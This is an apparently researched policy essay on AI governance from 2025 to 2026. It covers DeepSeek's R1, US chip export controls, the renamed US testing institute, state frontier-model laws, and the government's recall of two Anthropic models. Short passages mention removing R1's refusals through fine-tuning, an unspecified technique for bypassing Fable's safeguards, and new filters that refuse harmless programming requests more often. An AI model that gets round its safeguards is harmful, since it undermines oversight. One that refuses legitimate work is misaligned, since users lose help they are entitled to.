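Dario Amodei wrote that month that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then one of Anthropic's best models, had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train, so DeepSeek's $5.6 million run was several times cheaper. Many commentators instead compared the $5.6 million with the billions that American companies were spending on data centres, which made the run look hundreds of times cheaper. That comparison is less fair because it sets one training run against the cost of a whole business.

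DeepSeek trained V3 with about a sixth of the computation used for GPT-4, which was roughly the saving specialists expected. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *DeepSeek's Success Reinforces the Case for Export Controls* (2025), improvements in training methods had been equivalent to doubling computing power every 5 to 14 months. V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, so on that trend, matching GPT-4 would take between about 3 and 18 times less computation. V3 was also a better model than GPT-4, so the true gain was more than sixfold, but it did not break the trend.

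R1's abilities were not new either. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) identifies when a publicly available closed model first reached the score of each major open-weight model. For R1's score, this happened 130 days before R1's release, on the day OpenAI released o1-preview.

R1 mattered mainly because a Chinese company had matched OpenAI's new kind of model in about four months, with weaker chips, and had released the result for free. This was good reason to doubt that American companies were years ahead, but less reason to expect R1 to transform the economy. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that "no one actually used R1" for economically valuable work. That is surely an exaggeration, but the paper contrasts R1 with Chinese models of 2026 that can do much of the programming customers pay Anthropic for.

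Nvidia lost 17% of its market value on 27 January, or nearly $600 billion, the largest one-day loss any company had suffered. Investors feared that developers who could train models so cheaply would buy fewer chips. Three days later, the Foundation for American Innovation argued that cheaper training would instead increase demand for chips, just as oil reserves would have become more valuable if Henry Ford had found a way to drive ten times farther on the same petrol. Nvidia's later sales support that view, and by July the company was worth $4 trillion, more than before the fall.

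### The first three weeks

President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry on the day Nvidia's shares fell. Two days later, John Moolenaar and Raja Krishnamoorthi, the Republican chairman and senior Democrat of the House Select Committee on China (2025), wrote to national security adviser Michael Waltz with a list of requests.

They asked Waltz to consider controls on Nvidia's H20, a chip the company had designed for China after the government banned the H800. The H20 is much slower than the H100 at training models but good at running trained ones. They also wanted to stop federal agencies from buying AI systems based on Chinese models, except for intelligence and research, and to keep such systems out of critical infrastructure. They wanted strict licensing for countries such as Singapore, which accounted for 22% of Nvidia's revenue even though most of the chips sold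 there ended up elsewhere.

Like the senators at Altman's hearing, the two congressmen were using a surprise to promote existing proposals. They wrote that DeepSeek demonstrated what their committee had "long argued", and the committee had already written to the Commerce Department about chip rules on 2 January. They also wrote that DeepSeek's latest model had used the H20 extensively, although DeepSeek's report mentions only the H800.

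Senator Josh Hawley went much further, introducing a bill the same day to separate American and Chinese AI almost completely. It would have banned imports of Chinese AI technology, exports of American AI technology to China, joint research and American investment in Chinese AI companies. Because the import ban covered intellectual property and carried criminal penalties, some lawyers thought Americans could have gone to prison for downloading R1. Hawley had played a leading part in the 2023 hearings on the dangers of American models, and his bill illustrates how the subject had changed. Congress did not pass it.

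Bans on using DeepSeek's app on government devices were more successful. Texas banned it from state-owned devices on 31 January, and Australia, Taiwan, several South Korean ministries, New York and Virginia adopted similar measures within two weeks. They could copy earlier government bans on TikTok. The restrictions imposed little burden and responded to a real problem, since DeepSeek stored users' information in China, according to its privacy policy. They did not prevent anyone from running R1 on their own computers, which sends no data to DeepSeek.

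Italy's data protection authority acted faster than it had against ChatGPT. On 28 January it asked DeepSeek what personal data the company collected and where it stored the data. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. Because DeepSeek was giving its model away and denied operating in Italy, the authority had much less power over it than over OpenAI, which wanted Italian customers.

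#### From safety to rivalry

The AI Action Summit, the successor to the meetings at Bletchley Park and in Seoul, opened in Paris on 10 February. Vice-President JD Vance told the delegates that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety. He said the future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety" and warned other countries against buying technology from authoritarian governments. President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI, and the European Commission announced a plan to mobilise €200 billion. About 60 countries, including China, signed a declaration on "inclusive and sustainable" AI, but the United States and Britain refused. American and Chinese officials had both signed a warning of catastrophic harm from AI at Bletchley.

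The proposals that followed the surprise in 2023 were mostly about testing American models, while those in 2025 were about keeping chips from China, keeping Chinese software out of government and building data centres faster. Even CAISI, the former US AI Safety Institute, later published measurements of how far DeepSeek trailed American companies. In a March 2025 submission asking the government to protect companies from state AI laws, OpenAI cited DeepSeek as evidence that America's lead was narrow.

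R1 explains only part of this change. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on the day DeepSeek released R1. The next day, he and Altman announced Stargate, a $500 billion data centre plan that the companies involved had been preparing for months. France had chosen the name "Action Summit" long before R1's release. The new administration would have favoured building over safety testing even without R1, but R1 gave it a vivid example and made it easier to persuade Democrats.

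R1 was also an example of the proliferation that Anderljung and colleagues had warned about, since anyone could download it and train it to stop refusing requests. Politicians focused much less on this than on the model's Chinese origin.

### Two readings of the same facts

The United States had been limiting sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022. Within ten days of R1's release, two American think tanks had reached opposite conclusions about whether DeepSeek's success meant the limits had failed.

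Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that the controls might be speeding up China's progress. American engineers who can always get more chips have little reason to use them efficiently, whereas DeepSeek's engineers could not get the best chips in large numbers and so found ways to train with fewer resources. Brookings expected China to eventually make its own leading chips, and then to have both the hardware and the more efficient methods. It also pointed to a "robust black market" in controlled chips, and to companies' ability to rent chips in other countries without possessing them. It thought the United States should try to stay ahead by investing at home instead of hindering China. Brookings acknowledged that its argument depended on DeepSeek's cost figures being accurate.

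The Foundation for American Innovation thought the controls were working but needed time. Chinese companies could buy H800s legally until October 2023, so V3 was evidence of a gap in the old rules and was not much of a test of the stricter ones. A new generation of chips takes two to three years to develop and deliver, and Nvidia had only recently begun to ship its next one, Blackwell. The foundation expected the American lead in hardware to become "clear and compounding" as China's stock of older chips aged.

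The foundation and the House committee both quoted DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, who told an interviewer in 2024 that money had never been the company's problem, but bans on shipments of advanced chips were. This is fairly good evidence that the controls hurt, because he said it before R1's release, when Washington had no reason to pay attention to his views. But he also had an interest in getting the controls lifted.

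The foundation conceded that scarcity had forced DeepSeek to look for new techniques, but replied that nobody would advise Meta or OpenAI to give up 90% of their computing power to become more inventive. An example with invented figures supports this reply. If the controls left a Chinese company with a quarter of the chips it would otherwise have, and scarcity made it twice as efficient, it could do half as much as it could without the controls. The controls would help the company only if scarcity made it more than four times as efficient. Even then, American companies could copy the methods DeepSeek published and use them on far more chips.

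The argument that the controls backfire is stronger for chip manufacturing. If the controls lead Chinese companies to buy worse chips from Huawei, Huawei gets the customers, income and feedback it needs to make better ones. American companies cannot offset that gain by adopting methods from a published paper. But China had been trying to build its own chip industry for years before 2022, so the controls would have caused only part of any progress.

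#### What would tell them apart

Both sides could explain R1, so it could not settle the argument, but they made different predictions about the following years. If the controls work with a delay, Chinese models should fall further behind from 2025 onwards, and Chinese companies should keep trying hard to get American chips. If the controls backfired, the gap should close and Chinese companies should need American chips less and less.

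tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) explain in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* that the gap between Chinese and American models is poor evidence by itself. They divide the abilities of Chinese models into those that come from China's own computing power, talent and data, and those that come from the United States. The American part includes smuggled chips and *distillation*, which means training a model on the answers of a stronger one. If Chinese companies kept up mainly by distilling American models, a small gap would not show that scarcity had made them inventive. Nor would it show that the chip controls were useless, because restricting chips cannot stop companies from copying answers.

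A better test would compare how much computation Chinese and American companies used to reach the same level of performance, and measure how much of the Chinese companies' computation ran on chips that the rules were supposed to keep from China. DeepSeek published how much computation it used for V3. The amount run on restricted chips is much harder to find, since a company that uses smuggled chips has a strong reason to hide them.

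### Whether DeepSeek drove the decisions

The American government changed its chip rules repeatedly after R1, in both directions.

| Date | Decision | Effect on China's access | Likely influence of R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 January 2025 | Worldwide licensing rule | Tighter | None, since it came a week before R1 |
| April 2025 | Licences required for the H20 | Tighter | Moderate |
| 13 May 2025 | Government says it will not enforce the worldwide rule | Looser for third countries | Small |
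| July and August 2025 | H20 sales resume, with 15% of revenue for the government | Looser | Small |
| 8 December 2025 | Trump says Nvidia may sell the H200 | Much looser | Small |
| 19 November 2026 | Licences required for many data centres that serve Chinese companies | Tighter | Small |

The Biden administration's worldwide rule, usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, sorted countries into three groups. Close allies could buy chips fairly freely, most countries faced limits on how many they could buy, and China remained largely shut out. The rule also controlled exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies would have had to comply from 15 May 2025, but two days earlier the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) attributes the decision to protests from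 industry and American allies, who had objected to the rule before most of them had heard of R1.

The restriction on Nvidia's H20 chip is the policy that DeepSeek most likely caused. Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi asked for it on 29 January. On the same day Howard Lutnick, Trump's nominee for commerce secretary, told senators that Nvidia's chips were driving DeepSeek's model and that "it's got to end". In April the government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and Nvidia warned that it could lose up to $5.5 billion.

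But officials had been discussing a limit on the H20 since the Biden administration, and the government told Nvidia it was acting because China might use the chips in a supercomputer. The decision also came at the height of Trump's tariff dispute with Beijing. R1 probably brought the restriction forward, or helped its supporters win an argument that had already begun. That would fit Birkland's view that events speed up existing trends.

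The restriction lasted about three months. In July Nvidia announced that the government would grant the licences after all, and in August the company agreed to hand over 15% of the revenue. Officials linked the reversal to trade talks in which the United States wanted Chinese rare-earth magnets. Lutnick now said that selling China weaker chips would keep its developers "addicted" to American technology. Like Brookings' reasoning, this argument rests on the assumption that cutting China off would push it to build its own chips. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, had been making the same argument in public since the spring and had an obvious commercial interest in it.

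The H200 decision was a much larger concession, because the H200 does more than six times as many operations a second as the H20. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the decision followed a summit between Trump and Xi Jinping and months of lobbying by Huang. From January 2026 the government considered export applications one by one. It also put a 25% tariff on the chips, which Nvidia's Taiwanese manufacturer had to send through the United States on their way to China. According to The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*, which relies on three unnamed people, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau then pressed his staff to approve sales more quickly.

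Trade negotiations and Nvidia's lobbying explain the changes in US export policy better than R1 does. The government restricted a weak chip in April and allowed the sale of a much stronger one in December, although DeepSeek was no less impressive by then. R1's effect lasted perhaps six months, and it was stronger on what politicians said than on which chips China could buy.

#### Beijing's own restrictions

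The United States approved sales of H200 chips to ten Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but by then Beijing was reluctant to let them buy. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, reports that the first deliveries arrived only in August 2026, because the companies also needed Beijing's permission. Most of each company's US allowance, which James understood to be up to 100,000 chips, had to stay outside mainland China.

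In November Reuters reported that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong while Beijing withheld approval, and that several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of these and related chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without saying why or for how long.

This counts against Lutnick's hope of keeping China dependent, at least after three years of controls. It also complicates the evidence for both readings, because if Chinese companies were short of chips in late 2026, the shortage was partly Beijing's choice.

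#### The remote-access rule

The newest American rule deals with a weakness that Brookings and the Foundation for American Innovation both identified in January 2025. Export controls covered shipments of chips but not rentals, so a Chinese company could legally rent the same chips in Malaysia. BIS (2026), the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, said the new rule would stop companies from getting around the limits through data centres in third countries. Exporters now need a licence if they know that a data centre will provide more than a set amount of computing power to companies headquartered in China and certain other countries. The rule also requires licences for many chip sales to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil.

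The limit is 12 million units of what the government calls total processing performance. An H100 counts for about 15,800, so a data centre can still serve Chinese customers with the equivalent of about 760 H100s. That many chips could repeat V3's final training run in about five months. This is generous by the standards of January 2025 but very small by those of late 2026.

Moolenaar and Krishnamoorthi had wanted licences for Singapore 22 months earlier, and the House had passed a bill on remote access in 2024. These proposals were ready when R1 appeared, but they became policy only during a scandal over Megaspeed, a Singapore company that American investigators suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Huang resigned in November 2026 after scrutiny of his ties to Megaspeed's former head. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) reports that Treasury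 Secretary Scott Bessent had accused Lutnick's department of acting late against the company. Trump suggested that Lutnick may have waited to avoid a "blow up" with China. The same rule also repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule, eighteen months after the government had promised to.

### What has happened to the gap

The available measurements of China's distance from the frontier do not agree well, partly because they measure different things.

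| Source | Comparison | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Chinese and American models since 2023 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Raschka | R1 at its release, January 2025 | 130 days |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, spring 2026 | About 8 months |
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release, November 2026 | 64 days |
| Raschka | The same model on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |

How far behind DeepSeek appears depends heavily on the choice of tests. CAISI (2026) found that DeepSeek V4 Pro looked about two months behind on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but about eight months behind on CAISI's own selection, including some DeepSeek could not have seen. V4 Pro scored 90% to 96% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public test of graduate-level science, but 44% to 78% on an unpublished programming test. CAISI belongs to a government that wants American companies to be ahead, but it fixed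 its list of tests before it saw the results. Public tests therefore probably make Chinese models look closer than they are. Raschka's figures may have the same bias, and he notes that American companies may have reached these scores earlier with models they kept private.

Some signs still suggest that the gap narrowed in 2026. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that Chinese models trailed US models in performance by 6% in June, down from an average of 10% to 15% over the previous year. The first H200s reached mainland China only in August, so those deliveries cannot explain the change, though chips rented abroad might. Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models, many of them Chinese, have been about four months behind closed ones since January 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026)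 estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of the tasks that models can complete.

Neither reading, in its strongest form, fits the evidence well. The Foundation for American Innovation expected the controls to constrain Chinese companies more each year. Two years is long enough for the gap between American and Chinese models to have widened somewhat, but these figures show no clear widening. Chinese companies have not overtaken American ones either, as they might have if a shortage of chips were an advantage. Epoch AI finds that the leading model has been American since 2023.

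In January 2025 the foundation correctly warned that the United States could fall behind in open-weight models, which it expected governments and operators of critical infrastructure to prefer. By Raschka's measure, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, Amazon's Ergo, was about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Chinese companies rent American chips abroad and took the H200s their government let them have, which suggests that a shortage of chips still constrains them. Shan and Patel (2026), in *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, write that DeepSeek "cannot buy the compute it needs". CAISI found V4 Pro cheaper to use than the most comparable American model on five of seven tests, which fits Brookings' claim that scarcity encourages efficiency. But a shortage of chips can still hold back an efficient company.

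#### Huawei's chips

The evidence that the controls are helping China replace Nvidia has become much stronger since R1. In June 2026, *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* (Feng, 2026) reported that a DeepSeek model had gone through some of its later training on Huawei's Ascend chips. Feng wrote that Chinese chips had succeeded at running models but were struggling with the far more complex process of training them.

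By December DeepSeek was running one of its models, V4.1 Flash, on Ascend chips for ordinary users, and it had released the software for doing so, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). Other Chinese companies can now use that software. Shan and Patel describe an exchange in which Huawei provides hardware, and DeepSeek provides demanding work and skilled engineers to improve that hardware. They expect DeepSeek to rely mainly on Huawei by 2027 or 2028. American policy is only part of the reason, since they also mention pressure from inside China.

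DeepSeek's next main model, V5, may soon provide a more decisive test. In November 2026, TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) relayed a Chinese newspaper's report of the plan, and Li's *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (2026) gives the expected chip and year. If DeepSeek trains V5 entirely on Huawei's chips, and V5 does as well on unpublished tests as V4 did, the controls will have lost much of their power over China's best developers. The case that the controls backfired would then be much stronger, although Beijing's own policy would deserve part of the credit. If DeepSeek delays V5 or goes back to Nvidia to train it, that would support the view that chips are still what holds Chinese companies back.

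## Which policies of 2023 lasted and which were reversed

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The American testing institute, which the Biden administration announced in the same week as the order, was still operating in late 2026 under its third name. The voluntary commitments of July 2023 had no legal force, but three states have since turned parts of them into law. So how long a measure lasted depended less on its strictness than on its legal form, funding, supporters and association with one party.

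| Measure of 2023 | Legal form | Money and supporters | Party label | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | One president's signature | No budget of its own | Strongly Democratic | Revoked after less than 15 months |
| US testing institute | Existing Commerce Department powers | $10 million a year; broad support from industry | Weak | Working, but without a permanent head |
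| UK testing institute | Government decision | About $80 million a year; governments of both main parties | None | Working |
| AI summits | Invitation from a host country | Each host pays | None | Continuing, with less emphasis on safety |
| EU AI Act | Statute | A dedicated EU office; industry opposed parts of it | None | In force, with some duties postponed |
| White House commitments | None | The companies themselves | Weak | Partly absorbed into company policies and state laws |

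### What fell with the executive order

Republicans campaigned in 2024 on repealing Biden's order, which they called "dangerous". Trump needed neither a vote in Congress nor a public consultation to repeal it. The immediate effect was smaller than the announcement suggested, because agencies had already finished most of the tasks Biden had set them. The Council on Foreign Relations' *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order* judged that the repeal "had little substantive impact".

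The order's unfinished work was the most affected. In *Trump's Week One Actions on AI, What's Affected, and What Comes Next?*, written for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, Robusto sorted the order's results into finished projects, guidelines, programmes and regulations. He expected the finished projects, such as a government guide to the risks of generative AI, to survive. The two important regulations, on developers' quarterly reports and on cloud companies' foreign customers, were still proposals when Trump froze all pending rules on his first day, and neither became law.

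Trump could have kept the reporting duty by signing a new order under the Defense Production Act, the law Biden had used to impose it. But some Republicans in Congress thought Biden had misused the act, and the companies that had to report had little reason to ask for the duty to continue.

In a second order, signed on 23 January, Trump told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and to drop or revise whatever did not help to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He also gave his budget office 60 days to rewrite the rules on agencies' own use of AI. The new rules, issued that April, replaced Biden's categories of "rights-impacting" and "safety-impacting" AI with a single "high-impact" category. But agencies still had to test such systems before using them and have a chief AI officer.

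A programme that gave researchers free computing time also survived the revocation of the order that created it, and the administration's AI Action Plan later supported it. According to the law firm Wiley's *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration's AI EO* (2025), Trump at first also left in place two orders that Biden had signed in January 2025, on building data centres and on cybersecurity. Biden's signature was therefore not enough to get a policy reversed. Executive Order 14110 also had a reputation for restricting companies, even though it restricted them very little.

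### The American institute

Revoking Biden's order did not affect the AI Safety Institute because, as Robusto explains, the Commerce Department had created it under powers it already had. Many people had thought the institute was part of the order. More than 45 companies, universities and non-profits, including Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon and Palantir, had also asked the previous Congress to make the institute permanent by law. Robusto's own group helped lead that campaign, so he was not a neutral judge of the institute's popularity, but the list of companies is still good evidence of support. He correctly predicted that the new administration would keep the institute and give it a name that referred to innovation.

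Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI, in June 2025. ExecutiveGov quotes him as saying that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security". But FedScoop found that the institute's main role stayed "more or less the same". Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) reported that CAISI would concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as hacking and biological and chemical weapons, which Biden's officials had also wanted it to test for. CAISI put more emphasis on looking for hostile influence in foreign AI systems, which suited a government preoccupied with DeepSeek.

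CAISI gained access to more developers' models. MeriTalk reported that it renegotiated the August 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to fit the new administration's priorities. In May 2026 it also signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. By then it could test models from most of the leading American developers before release, though still only with the developers' consent.

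The institute itself was struggling, however. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report from November, put its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The administration hired a director in April 2026 and fired him within days. PYMNTS's *US AI Safety Chief Chris Fall Resigns After 3 Months* (2026) reported that his successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. The head of the institute's parent agency has since been its acting director. The institute also stopped publishing its assessments of models, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

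By October it had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, after Trump told agencies to stop using the term "artificial intelligence". That month Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House. According to the same report, Lutnick had already invited two White House officials to help manage the centre. ABC News found critics who feared politicians would soften the centre's findings to please the industry. Others hoped being closer to the president would bring it more money.

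Anton Leicht argued in 2024 that institutions like this needed a firmer legal basis more than the public needed new rules. In June 2026 a House committee voted for a bill by the Republican Jay Obernolte that would write the centre into law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). The vote is only an early step. Broad support has kept the centre from being abolished, but without a statute it has still been neglected.

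### Britain's institute and its missing bill

Rishi Sunak's institute had no basis in statute either, and it survived his defeat in the July 2024 general election. The new Labour government renamed it the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit, and said the institute would deal with serious security risks and not with bias or freedom of speech. The change brought the institute's language closer to that of the US government, but it kept its technical staff and continued to test frontier models.

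Britain's institute is now in better condition than the American one. The law cannot explain the difference, because the two had almost the same legal position. Funding is a more likely explanation, since the British institute has about eight times as much money. It was also never strongly identified with one party. Conservatives founded it and Labour ministers kept it, whereas the American institute had to show a hostile administration that it was useful.

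Labour had promised to go further by introducing binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models. The King's Speech of July 2024, which set out the new government's programme, mentioned such legislation only in general terms, and ministers had not introduced a bill by the end of 2025. British newspapers reported that ministers were waiting partly to avoid a quarrel with the Trump administration. The institute did not need approval from Parliament or Washington. A law had to pass Parliament, and it would have been awkward without Washington's approval because it would have affected mainly American companies.

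### From Bletchley to New Delhi

The summits had no permanent staff or treaty, so each host could decide their focus. Their names show how it changed, from Britain's AI Safety Summit to South Korea's AI Seoul Summit, France's AI Action Summit and, in February 2026, India's AI Impact Summit.

The Seoul meeting of May 2024 stayed closest to the original purpose. Sixteen companies, including firms from China, France, South Korea and the United Arab Emirates, made a more specific promise than companies had made at the White House. Each would publish a safety framework before the next summit, listing the risks the company would treat as intolerable. If a company could not keep a model's risks below that level, it would not develop or release the model. Nobody could enforce these promises, and each company chose its own limits.

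Nine months later, the United States and Britain refused to sign the Paris declaration, for different reasons. Vice-President Vance objected to excessive regulation, while the British government thought the text included too little on national security and on how countries would govern AI in practice. Britain had founded the summit series, which began with a joint warning about catastrophe.

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Britain commissioned from Yoshua Bengio, lasted better than the diplomacy. A second full edition came out in 2026, and American policy analysts were using its classification of risks that summer. Bengio's group needed only a modest budget and willing scientists, and governments could accept its evidence without agreeing on how to respond.

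### The EU's statute

The AI Act is the hardest of these measures to undo because the European Parliament and a large majority of national governments would have to agree to repeal it. The EU has postponed parts of it instead.

The duties for general-purpose models, which ChatGPT had greatly influenced, began to apply on schedule in August 2025. The Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. It can demand information from a developer, test a model, restrict the model's sale in the EU, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

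The rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to apply on the same day. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay, mainly because European standards bodies had not finished the technical standards that companies would use to show that they complied. The National Law Review reported that the amendment delaying the rules took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before they were due to apply. Most of the duties now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, start on 2 August 2028.

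Officials had worked on the high-risk rules in calm conditions since before 2021, but those rules were not ready on time. Negotiators added most of the chapter on general-purpose models in 2023, during the alarm, and it started on schedule. Roberta Romano's theory of crisis laws would suggest the opposite result. The chapter probably started on time because it applies to a small number of large developers and one office in Brussels enforces it, while the high-risk rules affect thousands of businesses and 27 sets of national authorities. Its success is still limited, since the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August and still has to deal with the outdated compute threshold.

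The delay also shows an advantage of a statute. Legislators could change the timetable without losing the rest of the law.

### How promises became state law

Many of the practices in the White House commitments continued after the revocation because companies had already written them into their own policies. The commitments had seemed the measure most likely to disappear, since companies had promised to keep them only until regulation arrived, and after the revocation Robusto was unsure whether companies would go on honouring them. Anthropic and OpenAI published safety frameworks in 2023, and Google did so shortly before the Seoul summit. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon followed around the time of the Paris summit. Anthropic adopted stricter safeguards against help with biological weapons in May 2025 under its framework.

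State legislators then made the practice compulsory.

| Step | Main demands on developers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Test models before release; report on their abilities and limits | No |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Publish a safety framework; hold back models that exceed its limits | No |
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Publish a framework and follow it; report serious incidents within 15 days; protect whistleblowers | Yes |
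| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Publish a framework; report serious incidents within 72 hours | Yes |
| Illinois's SB 315, from January 2027 | Similar duties, with yearly independent audits from 2028 | Yes |

New York's maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, according to the trade publication The Paypers. The law firm Morrison Foerster identified Illinois as the first state to require annual outside audits of large frontier developers.

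This sequence helps explain why Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 a year after vetoing SB 1047. SB 53 mostly required large companies to do what many already said they did, and Anthropic supported it. SB 1047 would have exposed developers to liability for harm caused by their models. But state laws also kept a weakness of the voluntary approach. Each company still writes most of its own safety framework, so a developer can comply more easily by setting vague standards than demanding ones.

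Trump tried to stop this trend with his executive order of 11 December 2025 against state AI laws. Newsom replied that it would give the administration "sole control over AI's implementation" and mean "no AI safeguards", according to Security Management's *Trump Signs AI EO*. The president can have the Justice Department sue a state or withhold some federal money from it, but he cannot repeal its laws. Biden's policy had been easy to cancel because it was an executive order, and using the same legal form limited what Trump could do to the states. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in December, and Illinois passed its own law the following summer.

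### The order Trump withdrew and then signed

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model whose hacking abilities alarmed the White House. Officials drafted an executive order under which developers could share such models with the government up to 90 days before release. Trump was due to sign it on 21 May with chief executives beside him, but he called off the signing a few hours beforehand.

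Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026) reported that David Sacks, Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk had all spoken to Trump since the previous evening. An unnamed source familiar with the discussions said that the president "just hates regulation" and that the order was "something doomers wanted". The reason Trump gave publicly was that the order could hinder the American lead over China. Nobody has shown what Zuckerberg and Musk asked for, and their companies did not comment.

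Trump signed a revised order on 2 June. Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026) highlighted the main change, a cut in the early-access period from 90 days to a month. The order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, has the National Security Agency (NSA), America's electronic intelligence service, lead classified tests of hacking ability and decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether its model is one of them. It can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive the model, and work with officials to choose those partners. Trump added that nothing in this section of the order authorised a mandatory licence.

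Trump's policy improved on Biden's order in one respect: the NSA measures what a model can do, so a small but dangerous model can qualify however little compute its developer used. But the policy covered only hacking, while Biden had also asked about biological weapons and models that evade human control. Trump put the Treasury, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security in charge. The Commerce Department, which houses the testing institute, was only to be consulted. A person in the industry told Axios that it was unclear what expertise the Treasury had.

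Two legal commentators disagreed about what was wrong with it. Olaizola Rosenblat (2026), in *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, thought it contained the right elements but should have been compulsory. Heath (2026), in *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State*, warned that it relied on broad executive discretion and bypassed the normal rulemaking process, an objection that soon looked more urgent than the first.

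### Two Anthropic models recalled

Officials had 60 days to design the voluntary framework. On the tenth day, 12 June, Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring an export licence before any foreign national could use its two most powerful models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The requirement covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate foreign nationals from its other users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone.

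The government was worried about a way of getting round Fable's safeguards. According to CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable*, a report by Amazon prompted the concern. Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern, and that the technique had found only minor, already known flaws that rival models could find too. It had tested the safeguards for thousands of hours before the launch, with the US government and Britain's institute among the testers. It also said that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law.

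Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, but CyberScoop also described the abilities in Amazon's report as "by all accounts" not cutting-edge. The administration's best reply is that officials could not wait for a dangerous technique to spread before acting. That would justify a short suspension while they investigated, but it does not explain why officials gave the company so little information.

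Jeffrey Kessler, the head of the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, defended the decision before a House committee in July. Asked whether Amazon's chief executive had lobbied the White House, he said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call", S&P Global (2026) reports. He said it came from the government's own evaluation of the risks, and named CAISI as the office that does such assessments. He confirmed that other departments had not reviewed the letter, and said the law did not require them to.

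#### A new use of an old law

The letter was a type of private notice that Commerce often uses to control chip sales. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, explains why this one was unusual. Lutnick relied on a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. Commerce had never before treated a model itself, as distinct from its weights or source code, as something it could control. It also treated using a model over the internet as an export, although it had said in three published opinions between 2009 and 2014 that remote access to software was not an export.

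Congress was considering a bill to give Commerce power over remote access, which suggests that many legislators thought Commerce lacked that power. The rule about military intelligence names countries such as China and Russia, but Lutnick's restriction applied to foreigners from every country. An American company with employees in Canada sued, arguing that Lutnick had exceeded his authority.

On 26 June Lutnick let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again. Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Fable had returned worldwide by 1 July. Anthropic had added filters that it said would block the technique 99.9% of the time, but would also refuse harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick wrote that his department had worked with the company to "analyze and approve" the model, although the government had disclaimed licensing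 four weeks earlier.

### Licensing without published rules

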